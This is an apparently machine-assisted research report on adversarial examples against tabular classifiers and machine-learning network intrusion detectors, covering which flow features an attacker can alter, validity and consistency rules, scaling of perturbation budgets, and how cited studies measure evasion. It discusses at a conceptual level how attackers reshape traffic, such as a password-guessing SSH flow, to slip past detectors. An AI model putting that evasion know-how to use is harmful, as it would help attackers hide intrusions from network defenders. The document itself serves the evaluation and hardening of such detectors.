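# Plausible adversarial examples in tabular data and network intrusion detection: feature-space checks and problem-space validity

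## Records, network flows and the meaning of a plausible change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. In the familiar cases, a faint change to a photograph's pixels makes a model misidentify the object, though the picture looks the same to a person. Many classifiers, however, work on rows of a table. Banks use these classifiers to score loan applications, hospitals to support a diagnosis, and security teams to sort network traffic into benign and malicious. To test how easy such a classifier is to fool, researchers usually take a row that it classifies correctly, edit the numbers, and run the classifier again.

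An edited row can describe something impossible, such as a 200-year-old loan applicant or a set of packets whose mean size exceeds that of the largest packet. Some researchers therefore add plausibility criteria, such as permitted ranges, rules that tie one feature to another, weights set by experts, or distance from real records. Others change the activity that the row records, such as the packets sent over the network or the commands an attacker types. The significance of fooling the classifier depends heavily on which of these methods the tester used.

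### From packets to numbers

A tabular classifier receives a feature vector, the list of numbers and categories for one record. The set of all possible vectors is the feature space. The original objects (loan applications, programs, packets) make up the problem space.

Categories must be converted to numbers before a model can do arithmetic on them. The usual method is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, one-hot encoded an income dataset with 12 features, which turned the eight categorical features into 98 columns. They avoided numbering the categories because that would impose an order the categories don't have. However, an attack that treats the 98 columns as unconstrained numbers can return invalid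 values, such as 0.4 in the "married" column.

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors traffic for signs of attack. Older systems either match traffic against signatures of known attacks or flag departures from normal behaviour (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*). This report concerns systems that learn from examples to distinguish benign traffic from malicious traffic.

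Most of these models classify network flows rather than packets. A flow is a summary of what passed between two endpoints. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues, 2026) describes how flows are produced. Somebody runs a command on a machine, the machine sends packets, a router captures them, and an extractor summarises them as flows. In the paper's example, a scan of a local network produces flows that include one to port 22, the usual port for the remote-login service SSH. The record for that flow lists 321 bytes in six packets one way and 451 bytes in nine packets the other.

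CICFlowMeter, a common flow extractor, groups packets into a flow if they share the same two addresses, two ports and transport protocol. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Applications* page, the first packet sets the forward direction, and the tool then computes more than 80 statistics, many separately for each direction. A flow ends when the connection closes or a time limit runs out.

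In a made-up TCP flow to an SSH service, the client sends 12 forward packets: one of 40 bytes, one of 600 and ten of 116. The forward total is 1,800 bytes, the mean packet size is 150 bytes, and the flow lasts 3 seconds, so the forward rate is 600 bytes per second. The flow belongs to a password-guessing attack, the NIDS flags it, and the attacker wants the forward total to read 2,400 bytes.

Extraction discards the order and contents of the 12 packets, so many different packet sequences share this one vector. Other vectors can be written to a file but correspond to no packet sequence. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* describes how tools that group packets and extract features differently can produce different records from the same captured packets.

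Features are scaled just before they enter the model, because neural networks train badly when byte counts run into the millions and a flag is 0 or 1. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, put flow features on a logarithmic scale, then subtracted the training mean and divided by the training standard deviation. An attack on the scaled vector moves in those units, so its size is hard to interpret until it is converted back to raw values. In Zaro's conversion, a step of ε multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ), where x is the raw value and σ is the feature's standard deviation on the log scale. Across the 42 features that could be altered, the median factor was 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. For a feature with a typical σ, going from 1,800 bytes to 2,400, an increase of a third, is a step of only about 0.09.

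### The data

Three public datasets come up often. NSL-KDD, a 2009 clean-up of data from a 1999 contest, has 148,517 records and 41 features, according to *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025). UNSW-NB15 has about 2.54 million records of normal traffic and nine types of attack, with 49 features including the label, according to UNSW, the Australian university that made it. CICIDS2017 covers five days of traffic on a test network in July 2017, and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page lists SSH password guessing among the attacks in the dataset.

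For this report, the main difference between these datasets is whether they include packet captures. UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017 do, so a tester can alter the traffic and extract the features again. NSL-KDD is a table of connections and, as IEEE's *NSL-KDD* page notes, not a packet capture, so someone working from it alone can only edit rows. It is also old, with traffic that goes back to synthetic network activity from 1998. FKIE-CAD, a German research group, advises using it with reservations, if at all.

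CICIDS2017 has faults of its own that directly affect plausibility. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen read the source code of CICFlowMeter and found that it closed a TCP flow at the first packet carrying a FIN flag, even though that flag only means that one side has finished sending. The remaining packets then became a separate flow, usually two packets long, with the same label as the real one. These fragments made up 25.9 percent of the dataset. A criterion that rewards closeness to the original records will therefore reward closeness to fragments created by a software error about a quarter of the time. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists several repaired versions, and Zaro's experiments use one of them.

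### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Here x is the original vector, y is its true label and f is the classifier. An attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) differs from y, usually while keeping δ small. The two most common measures of the size of δ are the L2 and L∞ distances. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single feature, however many others change.

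L2 and L∞ distances can both be misleading on tabular data. Suppose the attacker changes only the total bytes of the SSH flow, from 1,800 to 2,400. In raw units, both distances are 600. But 12 packets totalling 2,400 bytes over 3 seconds have a mean size of 200 bytes and a rate of 800 bytes per second. Correcting those two features as well raises the L2 distance to about 634 and leaves L∞ at 600. The inconsistent version therefore has the smaller L2 distance, while L∞ is the same for both. Rescaling the features doesn't change the L2 ordering, because the consistent edit always changes the same feature and others besides.

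Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs for chosen inputs, or builds a substitute model and hopes that inputs that fool it will also fool the target. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that even these outputs are hard to obtain in network intrusion detection, because a NIDS reports to its operators, not to the sender of the traffic.

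Most of the vocabulary comes from four standard attacks, all designed for images. They use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every feature by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the permitted distance after each one.
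- The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit and searches for a small change that flips the answer.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, picks out the features with most influence on the answer and changes those.

Decision-tree models, which do very well on tabular data, have no such gradient, so He and colleagues left them out of their experiments. Zaro instead ran a search that queries the model's score and keeps the changes that lower it.

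Studies usually report an attack success rate, whose meaning depends on its denominator. He and colleagues divide the number of misclassified adversarial examples by the number of all adversarial examples. If the classifier already missed one attack in ten before alteration, those misses can count as successes for the attack. A safer measure is the share of initially detected records that the classifier misses after alteration.

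### Why "too small to see" does not carry over

For photographs, a distance limit works reasonably well as a substitute for a person checking that the change is harmless. Every pixel has the same unit and range, commonly 0 to 255, and people still see the same content when many pixels change slightly.

The columns of a table have no common unit, and some can't be changed by a small amount. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers, give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, but the applicant is now a worse risk, so a model that rejects the loan is correct. The edit changed the right answer along with the model's answer, so it isn't an adversarial example in any useful sense. Network features are similar. As elShehaby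 and Matrawy observe, a flag can't go above 1, and some protocol numbers have no protocol assigned to them.

Features also depend on one another. Zaro checked eight identities that follow from how CICFlowMeter computes its output, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. All eight held in every clean test flow. After the attacks, between 74% and 93% of altered flows, averaged over the identities, broke an identity that involved a changed feature, even though Zaro had clipped values to the training range, rounded integer features and put each minimum, mean and maximum back in order. Smaller budgets hardly helped, because whether an identity breaks depends on which features change together and very little on the size of the change. At ε = 0.05, the smallest budget tried, the figure was still 74% to 81%.

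"Imperceptible" has a clear meaning for tabular data only when the tester specifies who or what will inspect the data, a question that gets too little attention. He and colleagues argue that people spot changes in a table more readily than in a picture, and they illustrate this with two versions of a diabetes record. That is fair for a clinician reading one patient's file. In a NIDS, however, software passes each flow from the extractor to the model, and an operator learns of it only if the model raises an alert, so no person examines a flow that evades detection. Automated checks or a second detector may still process that flow, but they will pick up different changes from those a person would see.

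### Four properties that papers run together

A record is **valid** if it follows all the stated rules on feature values and the relations between features. It is **plausible** if, by some stated criterion, it looks like a record that could occur in the data. A change is **imperceptible** if a named observer, or a measure standing in for one, would not notice it. An altered record is **realisable** if the attacker can take some action that produces it and still achieves the attacker's aim.

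A record can have any one of these and lack another, as some variations on the SSH flow show.

| Altered record | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The total reads 1,801 bytes; 12 packets and a mean of 150 stay as they were | Imperceptible, by size of change | Valid: 12 × 150 is 1,800 |
| The same 1,800 bytes in 3 microseconds, at 600 million bytes per second | Valid, if no rule limits speed | Plausible, by closeness to real SSH flows |
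| A long working session with many kilobytes of replies from the server | Plausible | Realisable: the server sends no such replies to someone without the password |
| The same guessing attack, run a hundred times more slowly | Realisable | Imperceptible: durations and gaps change enormously |

The entry in the second row is conditional because adding a rule on speed would make the same record invalid. Validity is always relative to a list of rules, and the quality of that list is limited by its author's knowledge of the domain.

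The properties aren't wholly independent. A flow that an extractor computed from real packets must satisfy every correct rule, so if a real flow breaks one, the rule or the extractor is wrong. The reverse doesn't hold because, as Zaro notes, even flows that satisfy all eight identities may have no packet sequence behind them. A realisable flow can also be implausible, since an attacker can send very odd traffic. The last row of the table is a simple case of what Verkerken and colleagues call a host-space perturbation, which is a different set of actions on machines the attacker controls, chosen to reach the same goal without detection.

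Papers separate imperceptibility from validity in different ways, which makes them hard to compare. He and colleagues list seven properties under "imperceptibility", including staying within sensible ranges and respecting dependencies between features, so part of what they call imperceptibility is validity. *TabAttackBench* (2025) scores imperceptibility with four measures: how many features change, how far the record moves, how much the changed features deviate from their original values, and how far the attack disturbs features that normally vary little. A record can score well on all four and still be invalid, for example because its total is inconsistent with its mean.

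Dyrmishi and colleagues use "feasibility" to mean roughly what validity means here, plus limits on which features may change. All 53 papers in their review measured whether the attack worked, and 44 dealt with feasibility in some form. But only 28 enforced relations between features, only 11 considered plausibility, and six examined whether the altered record still meant the same thing. The review left out attacks that operate before feature extraction, so its counts don't show how often researchers alter the original object. Within feature space, the counts suggest that claims of "realistic" examples most often rest on value ranges and fixed columns.

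### The order of the work

The first step is to write down the claim under test, because different claims need different evidence. The claim that a classifier's answers are stable when its inputs change slightly is about a model, and edits to the feature vector can test it. The claim that an outsider with one machine can get password guessing past a NIDS is about an attacker, who has no access to the vector. A result that supports one claim can be a very poor guide to another. One of Zaro's models, a neural network for tables called FT-Transformer, still detected 94.6% of known attack flows under the worst alteration tried up to ε = 0.2, but it detected on average 22.8% of flows from kinds of attack missing from its training data.

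Next, before running any attack, the tester decides what may change and by how much. A tester who sets these limits afterwards can choose ones that make the result look better. In the SSH flow, the attacker can change the client's packet sizes and timing, but can influence the server's replies only indirectly, if at all.

The tester then checks whether the record's values are legal, whether its features agree with one another, and whether the record as a whole resembles real traffic by a criterion the tester can name. A record with a total of 2,400 bytes and an inconsistent mean of 150 fails this check, which takes very little computation.

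A record that passes the checks still needs traffic that produces it. Adding 50 bytes to each of the 12 packets would bring the total to 2,400 bytes, and so would adding four packets of 150 bytes. The two changes give different packet counts and mean packet sizes, so the model may treat them differently. The tester has to pick one, generate the traffic, extract the features again, and confirm that the total is 2,400 bytes and that the server still receives the password guesses.

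## Which values an attacker may change, and within what limits

A network attacker can affect the feature vector only through traffic, so a tester choosing which features may be edited has to start from what the attacker's machines can do.

### What the attacker controls

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, assume an attacker who already has a foothold on at least one machine in the monitored network and wants to stay there undetected. They describe this attacker by five kinds of power over the detector:

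- Training data: whether the attacker can read or add to the records the detector learns from.
- Feature set: how much the attacker knows about which features the detector uses.
- Detection model: how much the attacker knows about the inside of the trained model.
- Oracle: whether the attacker can send inputs and learn the detector's answers.
- Manipulation depth: whether the attacker changes the traffic or the features computed from it.

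According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the most realistic attacker alters real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and can't reach the training data. The detector and its data are usually on well-protected machines. Some of the features are easier to learn, because many detectors use similar ones and an expert can guess that they include duration and byte counts. An attacker can get feedback if the system automatically blocks what it flags, or by getting into its logs or buying the same commercial product and experimenting on that copy.

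In an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward that the paper reviews, an attacker who knew only some of the features still reduced detection from 99.9% to 70% by altering the contents of real packets.

An attacker would have to take over the component that computes the feature vector to edit it directly, and anyone with that much control has easier ways to avoid detection. A feature-space attack therefore simulates someone who modifies traffic, and it should change only features that the attacker's packets can affect.

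### From packets to a list of features

In the SSH flow from the previous section, the attacker controls the client's packets but not the server's replies. The usual rule is therefore that the attacker may not change features of the traffic that the victim sends.

Zaro applied the rule to 82 flow features and let the attacker change 42 of them. These cover the number, size and timing of forward packets, flow duration, gaps between packets, and totals and rates for the whole flow. Server responses, TCP flags, protocol fields and initial window sizes stayed fixed. Zaro acknowledges that some of the 42 are debatable, because a statistic such as bytes per second for the whole flow depends partly on the victim's replies. Including them makes the simulated attacker too strong. This doesn't weaken Zaro's argument that robustness scores are higher than detection of new attacks, because a weaker attacker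 would only raise the robustness scores. But it would bias a test meant to show that a detector is easy to fool.

Sorting features only into changeable and fixed leaves no good place for statistics computed from other values. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three groups: features the attack modifies, related features recalculated from them, and features left unchanged. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) divides features by who controls them. Some are directly controllable, some depend on the remote host or the network, and some are aggregates that the attacker can shift only by repeating a behaviour across many flows. One such aggregate is the NSL-KDD feature that counts recent connections to the same host. An attacker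 can lower it by connecting less often, but that changes many records at once, so editing it in a single row makes little sense.

Li also shows that an attack can still have a small effect when a detector drops the features on the attacker's list but keeps features computed from them. When Li restricted a detector to features that the attacker could reach neither directly nor through a calculation, none of 180 attack attempts changed the detector's input, but the restriction lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points.

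Many studies do not let the attacker change the victim's traffic, but some do. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, treat the bytes sent by the destination as changeable, along with source bytes, duration and port numbers. This is reasonable for malware that reports to a command server, because the attacker runs both ends of the connection, but hard to defend for password guessing, where the destination is the victim's server. Which features are changeable therefore depends on the type of attack, and a single list for a whole dataset will be wrong for some of the attacks in it.

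What an attacker may change also depends on the application. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of phishing and intrusion detectors, limited only the size of each change. The paper defends this for phishing, where the attacker builds the web page and so controls most of the features, but concedes that in network data such edits can produce records that no real flow could generate. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also edited network features without protocol checks. They sensibly interpret the result as a weakness of the model and don't claim that an attacker could send the traffic.

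*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) argues that attacks can succeed even when the attacker cannot change a sizeable set of features. Its experiment froze randomly chosen sets and involved more than 17 million adversarial examples. But a random set is a poor substitute for the features a server controls, which come in related groups. When those server-controlled features were frozen, attacks hardly affected Zaro's tree-based models. An exact search showed that, for at least 99.8% of the attack flows tested against a random forest, no permitted change up to ε = 0.2 would evade detection. Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on server responses and flags, but did not verify this. If he is right, much of the measured robustness comes from the choice of frozen features, and a tester who chose differently could get a very different score.

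### Where the minimum and maximum come from

The list specifies which features an attacker may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a systematic review, adds four more conditions for a valid adversarial flow: binary features are 0 or 1, decimal features stay in their allowed range, only one category is active at a time, and relationships between features are preserved. A tester can take the allowed range from at least four sources, and the choice affects which records are permitted.

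Testers most often take the limits from the training data, recording the smallest and largest value of each feature. Min-max normalisation uses the same two numbers to replace x with (x − min) / (max − min), so that the training values run from 0 to 1. *NetDiffuser* (2026) first states the standard adversarial-example problem, in which the only limit is that every altered value stays between 0 and 1, and then adds rules specific to networks. Clipping to [0,1] after normalisation enforces only the training range. It rules out a valid flow that is larger than any in the training set, but allows a fractional packet count such as 12.4. If the tester standardised the features instead, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, clipping to [0,1] would confine each value to the range between the mean and one standard deviation above it, which has no useful meaning.

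Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) argue in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* that a record should fit its type of attack as well as the domain. Their method, A2PM, keeps a separate interval of feature values for each class. It alters a feature by adding or subtracting a random fraction of the interval's width, by default between 0.1 and 0.3, and caps the new value at the interval's ends.

Keeping each value within the interval observed for its class rules out changes that would make password guessing look like a flood of traffic. However, a class may contain little variety. The password-guessing labels in CICIDS2017 refer to a single tool, Patator, so an interval drawn from those flows mostly describes how Patator behaved on the test network. Traffic from another tool, or from Patator with other settings, could fall outside that interval and still be password guessing.

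A2PM can also update its intervals as new batches of data arrive, by averaging the old limit with the new batch's limit. If the first batch has a maximum of 1,000 and the second has a maximum of 400, equal weighting gives a new limit of 700, which excludes a genuine flow with a value of 900 from the first batch. A tester who uses this option should check the original records against the final intervals.

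Some methods only let a record's values rise above their original levels. Alhussien and colleagues describe earlier work that uses this rule. The reasoning is that an attacker can pad packets or send extra ones, but needs at least the original traffic to carry out the attack. The rule works for totals and counts when the attacker can only add traffic, but it fails for averages. If the SSH client sends four more packets of 40 bytes, the count rises from 12 to 16 and the total from 1,800 to 1,960 bytes, but the mean falls from 150 to 122.5. The rule also excludes an attacker who spreads the guesses over more connections, which lowers the total in each flow.

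Some limits come from the protocol or the software. Alhussien and colleagues give the example of a packet's time-to-live, which limits how many routers the packet can pass through. A value of 257 is invalid because the field's maximum is 255. Apruzzese and colleagues mention that a TCP packet can't exceed 64 KB and that some flow collectors cap the duration of a flow. Limits of this kind hold for every record, whatever the training data contain, but they are often very loose. For example, few real packets come near 64 KB.

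Limits on values are also easy to get wrong. Alhussien and colleagues list a TCP window value above 255 as invalid, but the TCP header's 16-bit window field allows values up to 65,535. The limit of 255 presumably comes from the dataset or its extractor, so it may be right for that dataset's column but wrong for network traffic in general.

The protocol and the collector are the best sources of limits for checking validity, because a record beyond those limits is impossible. Limits taken from the single record being modified are useful when the simulated attacker can only add traffic. Ranges from the training data or from one class describe only the recorded values, so they are better treated as evidence of plausibility. A tester who discards records for exceeding these ranges should report that count separately.

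### What scaling does to a limit

The same perturbation budget can permit very different changes in the original units, depending on how the tester scaled the features. For example, if a byte count runs from 0 to 10⁸ in the training data and the tester scales it linearly to between 0 and 1, an attack that adds 0.1 to the scaled value adds 10 million bytes.

If the tester takes log(1 + x) before scaling, the scaled value is log(1 + x) / log(1 + 10⁸). Adding 0.1 to it multiplies 1 + x by (1 + 10⁸)^0.1, or about 6.3.

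| Scale | 1,800 bytes becomes | 50 million bytes becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,001,800 | 60 million |
| log(1 + x) | about 11,360 | 100 million, clipped from about 315 million |

Under the linear-scale budget, the SSH client can send more than 5,000 times as much data, while a large transfer can grow by only a fifth. Under the logarithmic-scale budget, small and large flows can grow by the same factor until they reach the upper limit. Neither budget is small for the SSH flow, since the change from 1,800 to 2,400 bytes is a step of 0.000006 on the linear scale and about 0.016 on the logarithmic one.

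The linear result also depends on the largest record in the training data. If the maximum were 10⁶ instead of 10⁸, the same step of 0.1 would add 100,000 bytes. One unusually large download in the training set can therefore make the permitted change to every other flow a hundred times larger, even though the stated budget stays the same.

For this reason, budgets from different papers are rarely comparable. In Zaro's units, a step of 0.1 multiplies a typical feature by about 1.4. The budget also does not always apply to the final record. Li limits the initial change to the directly controllable features, then recalculates others from them, and the recalculated features can change by more than the limit. A tester should convert each budget into bytes, packets and seconds for a few typical records before running the attack, to catch "small" steps that are unrealistic, such as one that would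 add 10 million bytes to a password guess.

### Whole numbers, flags and categories

Gradient-based attacks produce decimals, but a packet count has to be a whole number and a binary feature has to be 0 or 1. Rounding is the usual fix, but it can undo the attack, so the tester must run the classifier again on the rounded record.

Small differences in how researchers write or program these rules can let invalid values through. Alhussien and colleagues explain that binary features have only two possible values, but their formula accepts any value in the interval [0,1], including 0.4. They also require the columns of a one-hot group to sum to 1, but without the binary rule, this would still allow a protocol that is 0.4 TCP and 0.6 UDP.

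The value of one categorical feature can also limit the values of others. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, use the protocol to decide which services and connection states a record may have. A TCP record may use SSH or the mail protocol SMTP, among other services, while a UDP record may use NTP, which synchronises clocks, or SNMP, which manages network devices. They draw these lists from knowledge of the protocols and from the data.

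A2PM relies on the data alone. It records which combinations of categories occur in each class and replaces the original combination with another from the record. If the tester locks some features, the method considers only combinations that match the locked values. Every replacement is therefore a combination that has been observed before, but the method excludes legal combinations that the dataset lacks.

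Expert-written rules can also exclude valid traffic. DNS, the system that looks up internet names, mostly uses UDP but also uses TCP, for instance when a reply is too long. Alhussien and colleagues give DNS over TCP as an example of invalid traffic, but a filter with this rule would throw out genuine flows. The simplest safeguard is to run every rule on the unaltered data first and investigate each genuine record that fails.

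### How many examples fail

Grini and colleagues measured how often standard attacks break such rules. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers on NSL-KDD and attacked it using only malicious records. They used seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, which the previous section introduced. The other three were BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, DeepFool, which looks for a small change that moves a record across the model's decision boundary, and ZOO, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs.

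The share of invalid examples was as high as 80.3%, depending on the attack, and was lowest for Carlini-Wagner. Grini and colleagues considered JSMA the most practical attack because it alters few features, and PGD, FGSM and BIM less suitable because they alter all of them. After filtering, severity fell by 52.49% to 99.84% for most attacks. Grini and colleagues don't define severity, but it appears to be the share of malicious records that the classifier misses.

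They then tried the examples made for this network on other models. Some of the severity figures, in percent before and after filtering, are:

| Model | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.32 → 25.55 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 53.80 → 1.70 |
| Random forest | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 48.03 → 4.27 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 38.42 → 0.85 |
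| Convolutional network | 23.83 → 9.98 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 54.38 → 0.16 |

PGD looks like the most dangerous of the three attacks before filtering but is almost harmless afterwards. Ranking attacks without considering validity can therefore be badly misleading. I think this is the most useful finding in the paper.

The exact sizes of the drops are less certain. The figure for JSMA against k-nearest neighbours rises after filtering, which can't happen if the filter only removes examples and the denominator stays the same. Either Grini and colleagues divided by the number of surviving examples, or the filter altered some records enough to change their classification. After filtering, DeepFool, PGD and BIM also have identical figures, to two decimals, against each of four models. Those figures may mostly count malicious records that the models would have missed without any attack.

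The printed algorithm also makes it unclear what counted as invalid. The text describes rounding binary features to the nearest whole number, while the algorithm "casts" them to integers. In most programming languages, casting drops the decimals, so a TCP column that an attack lowers from 1 to 0.99 becomes 0, and the record no longer counts as TCP. Rounding would have restored it to 1. If an attack slightly changes every column, many of its examples could therefore be marked invalid because of the cast.

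The algorithm covers only the TCP case. It tests the protocol columns and the binary fields, then checks whether at least one permitted service and at least one permitted connection state equal 1. A record with both SSH and SMTP set to 1 would pass, although the text excludes it. The algorithm doesn't test the range of continuous features or the arithmetic between them, so the 80.3% doesn't include records that fail only for those reasons.

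### Impossible records that pass

Even if a tester correctly applies all the range, type and category rules to the SSH flow, an attack could still change the service from SSH to SMTP. Both run over TCP, so the record is valid under these rules, but the password guesses would now go to a mail server. Alhussien and colleagues hold the service fixed, but this prevents the problem only if the destination port is also fixed, and they allow port numbers to change.

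An attack could also raise the number of bytes in the server's replies. The new value may be well within range, and a filter like the one Grini and colleagues published has no information about who sent the bytes, so only the list of changeable features blocks this edit.

Neither precaution rules out the 10,001,800 bytes from the scaling example. The client sends those bytes, and the total is a whole number within the training range of 0 to 10⁸. The packet count, still 12, is also within its range. But the 12 packets would have to average more than 833,000 bytes each, over 12 times the largest size that TCP traffic allows.

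## Checking that the features of one record agree

The flow of 10,001,800 bytes in 12 packets fails once the tester compares columns, since the total has to equal the number of packets times their mean size. Most relations of this kind take one of three forms:

| Form | Example | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Total bytes = packets × mean size | The absolute difference between the two sides |
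| Ordering | Minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum | How far the mean lies outside the limits, or 0 if it lies inside |
| Conditional | If the server sent no packets, every statistic about its packets is 0 | The largest absolute value among those statistics, or 0 if the condition doesn't apply |

The residual measures how badly a record breaks a rule. A residual of 0 means that the record satisfies the rule exactly.

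### Residuals and tolerances

In the SSH flow, the client sends 12 packets with a mean size of 150 bytes over 3 seconds. If an attack raises the total from 1,800 to 2,400 bytes and changes nothing else, the residual for the total is |2,400 − 12 × 150| = 600 bytes. The rate column still shows 600 bytes per second, but the new total implies 800, so the residual for the rate is 200 bytes per second. If the attack also changes the mean to 200 bytes and the rate to 800 bytes per second, both residuals are 0. The record also satisfies the ordering rule, because the new mean of 200 bytes lies between the smallest packet (40 bytes) and the largest (600 bytes).

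Genuine records can have residuals slightly above 0 because software stores decimals with limited precision, so testers allow a tolerance. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026) treat a rule as broken when the residual exceeds 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁵ × s, where s is the largest absolute value in the comparison, with a minimum of 1. For the edited SSH flow, the tolerance is 0.025 bytes, so the residual of 600 breaks the rule. Changing the total from 1,800 to just 1,801 would also break it. But for a flow of 50 million bytes, the tolerance is about 500 bytes.

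A tolerance must also allow for rounding by the extractor. Suppose 12 packets total 1,810 bytes and the extractor writes their mean as 150.83. Multiplying back gives 1,809.96. The residual of 0.04 exceeds the tolerance of about 0.019, although the record is genuine. The tester will notice this when running the rules on unaltered data, and can widen the tolerance for that column.

An attack can evade a conditional rule by changing its condition. For example, if a rule forbids reply times when the server sent no packets, an attack can raise the server's packet count from 0 to 1 and then invent reply times without breaking the rule. Espindola and colleagues prevent this by reading the condition from the original record. They also count a violation only if the original record passed the same rule, so they don't attribute errors already in the data to the attack.

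### Rules from experts and from the extractor

Experts can write many rules from general knowledge, but some hold more widely than others. In *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025) trace rules to three origins, which are general principles (queues build up before packets are lost), protocols (only TCP traffic has TCP flags), and the setup of a particular network. Of the 72 rules they compiled for CIDDS, a dataset of enterprise traffic, 30 came from the network's setup. A flow that breaks one of those 30 may be unusual for that network but still possible, so these rules are better used as tests of plausibility.

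Expert rules for other tables can have the same weakness. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) used four rules that earlier researchers had written for a bank's marketing data. One requires the outcome of the previous campaign to be "unknown" if the bank has never contacted the client before, which is close to a definition. Another requires students to be single and no older than 35, and a third requires administrative staff to have secondary education. Almost all the records satisfy the last two rules, but a married student or an administrative worker with a degree could open a bank account.

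The extractor is a firmer source, because it computes the columns from the same packets by fixed formulas. The formulas can be hard to find, though. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with CICIDS2018, a successor to CICIDS2017, and found no explicit formulas in the existing resources, so they worked them out themselves. Two of the formulas show how easily a tester could guess wrong:

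- Forward packets per second equals forward packets × 10⁶ / duration, because the dataset gives duration in microseconds. A tester who assumed seconds would reject nearly every genuine flow.
- The download-to-upload ratio equals backward packets / forward packets with the decimals dropped. For 9 backward and 12 forward packets, the correct entry is 0, and a check that expects 0.75 would fail.

Their attack could change five features: duration, and the packet count and total bytes in each direction. It then recalculated eight others and left the rest unchanged. The eight do not include the mean and standard deviation of forward packet lengths, which CICFlowMeter also outputs. If this attack raised the SSH total to 2,400 bytes, the average forward segment size would become 200, while the mean forward packet length would presumably stay at 150. An attack can therefore apply every formula on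 a partial list and still produce an inconsistent record.

### Learning rules from data

If nobody has written the rules down, a program can look for patterns that hold in every record. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every rule of a chosen form and deletes each one that any record breaks.

Suppose the data contain SSH over TCP, NTP over UDP, and DNS over both. The surviving rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, as intended. But if the data had contained no DNS over TCP, the algorithm would also have forbidden that legitimate combination.

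The algorithm works with sets of values, so Sheatsley and colleagues grouped each continuous feature into ranges. A rule can then link one range to another, but it can't require a total to equal a count times a mean. If 1,800 and 2,400 bytes fall in the same range, no learned rule will detect the edited SSH flow. The number of candidate rules also grows exponentially with the number of features. To keep it manageable, Sheatsley and colleagues cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered their models' accuracy from 77% to 70%. Their second dataset, on phishing websites, had 10 features.

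Sheatsley and colleagues could also choose how strict the rules should be. At the strictest setting, the rules accept only the records they were learned from, so the program has memorised the data. To give the attacker as much freedom as possible, they chose the most permissive setting and obtained 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for phishing.

They then attacked their models with PGD. Beyond ten steps, at least 60% of the examples on either dataset broke a rule, and as many as 82% did. Their own attack changes one feature at a time, and at most 10% of its examples broke a rule after ten steps.

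Sheatsley and colleagues' 82% is close to the 80.3% that Grini and colleagues found with hand-written rules, but the two figures measure different failures. Grini and colleagues' attacks could give categorical features fractional values. Sheatsley and colleagues prevented this during the attack, so their figure mostly reflects disagreement between features.

Valid adversarial examples can be common even when an attack often breaks the rules. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that the rules make models harder to fool, and their attacks produced examples that both obeyed the rules and fooled the phishing model in at most 60.0% of cases. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% on the same dataset, with the same kind of rules, using an attack designed for tables. The 82% therefore describes PGD, which ignores the rules, and is a poor guide to what a better attack could do.

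### Genuine records that learned rules reject

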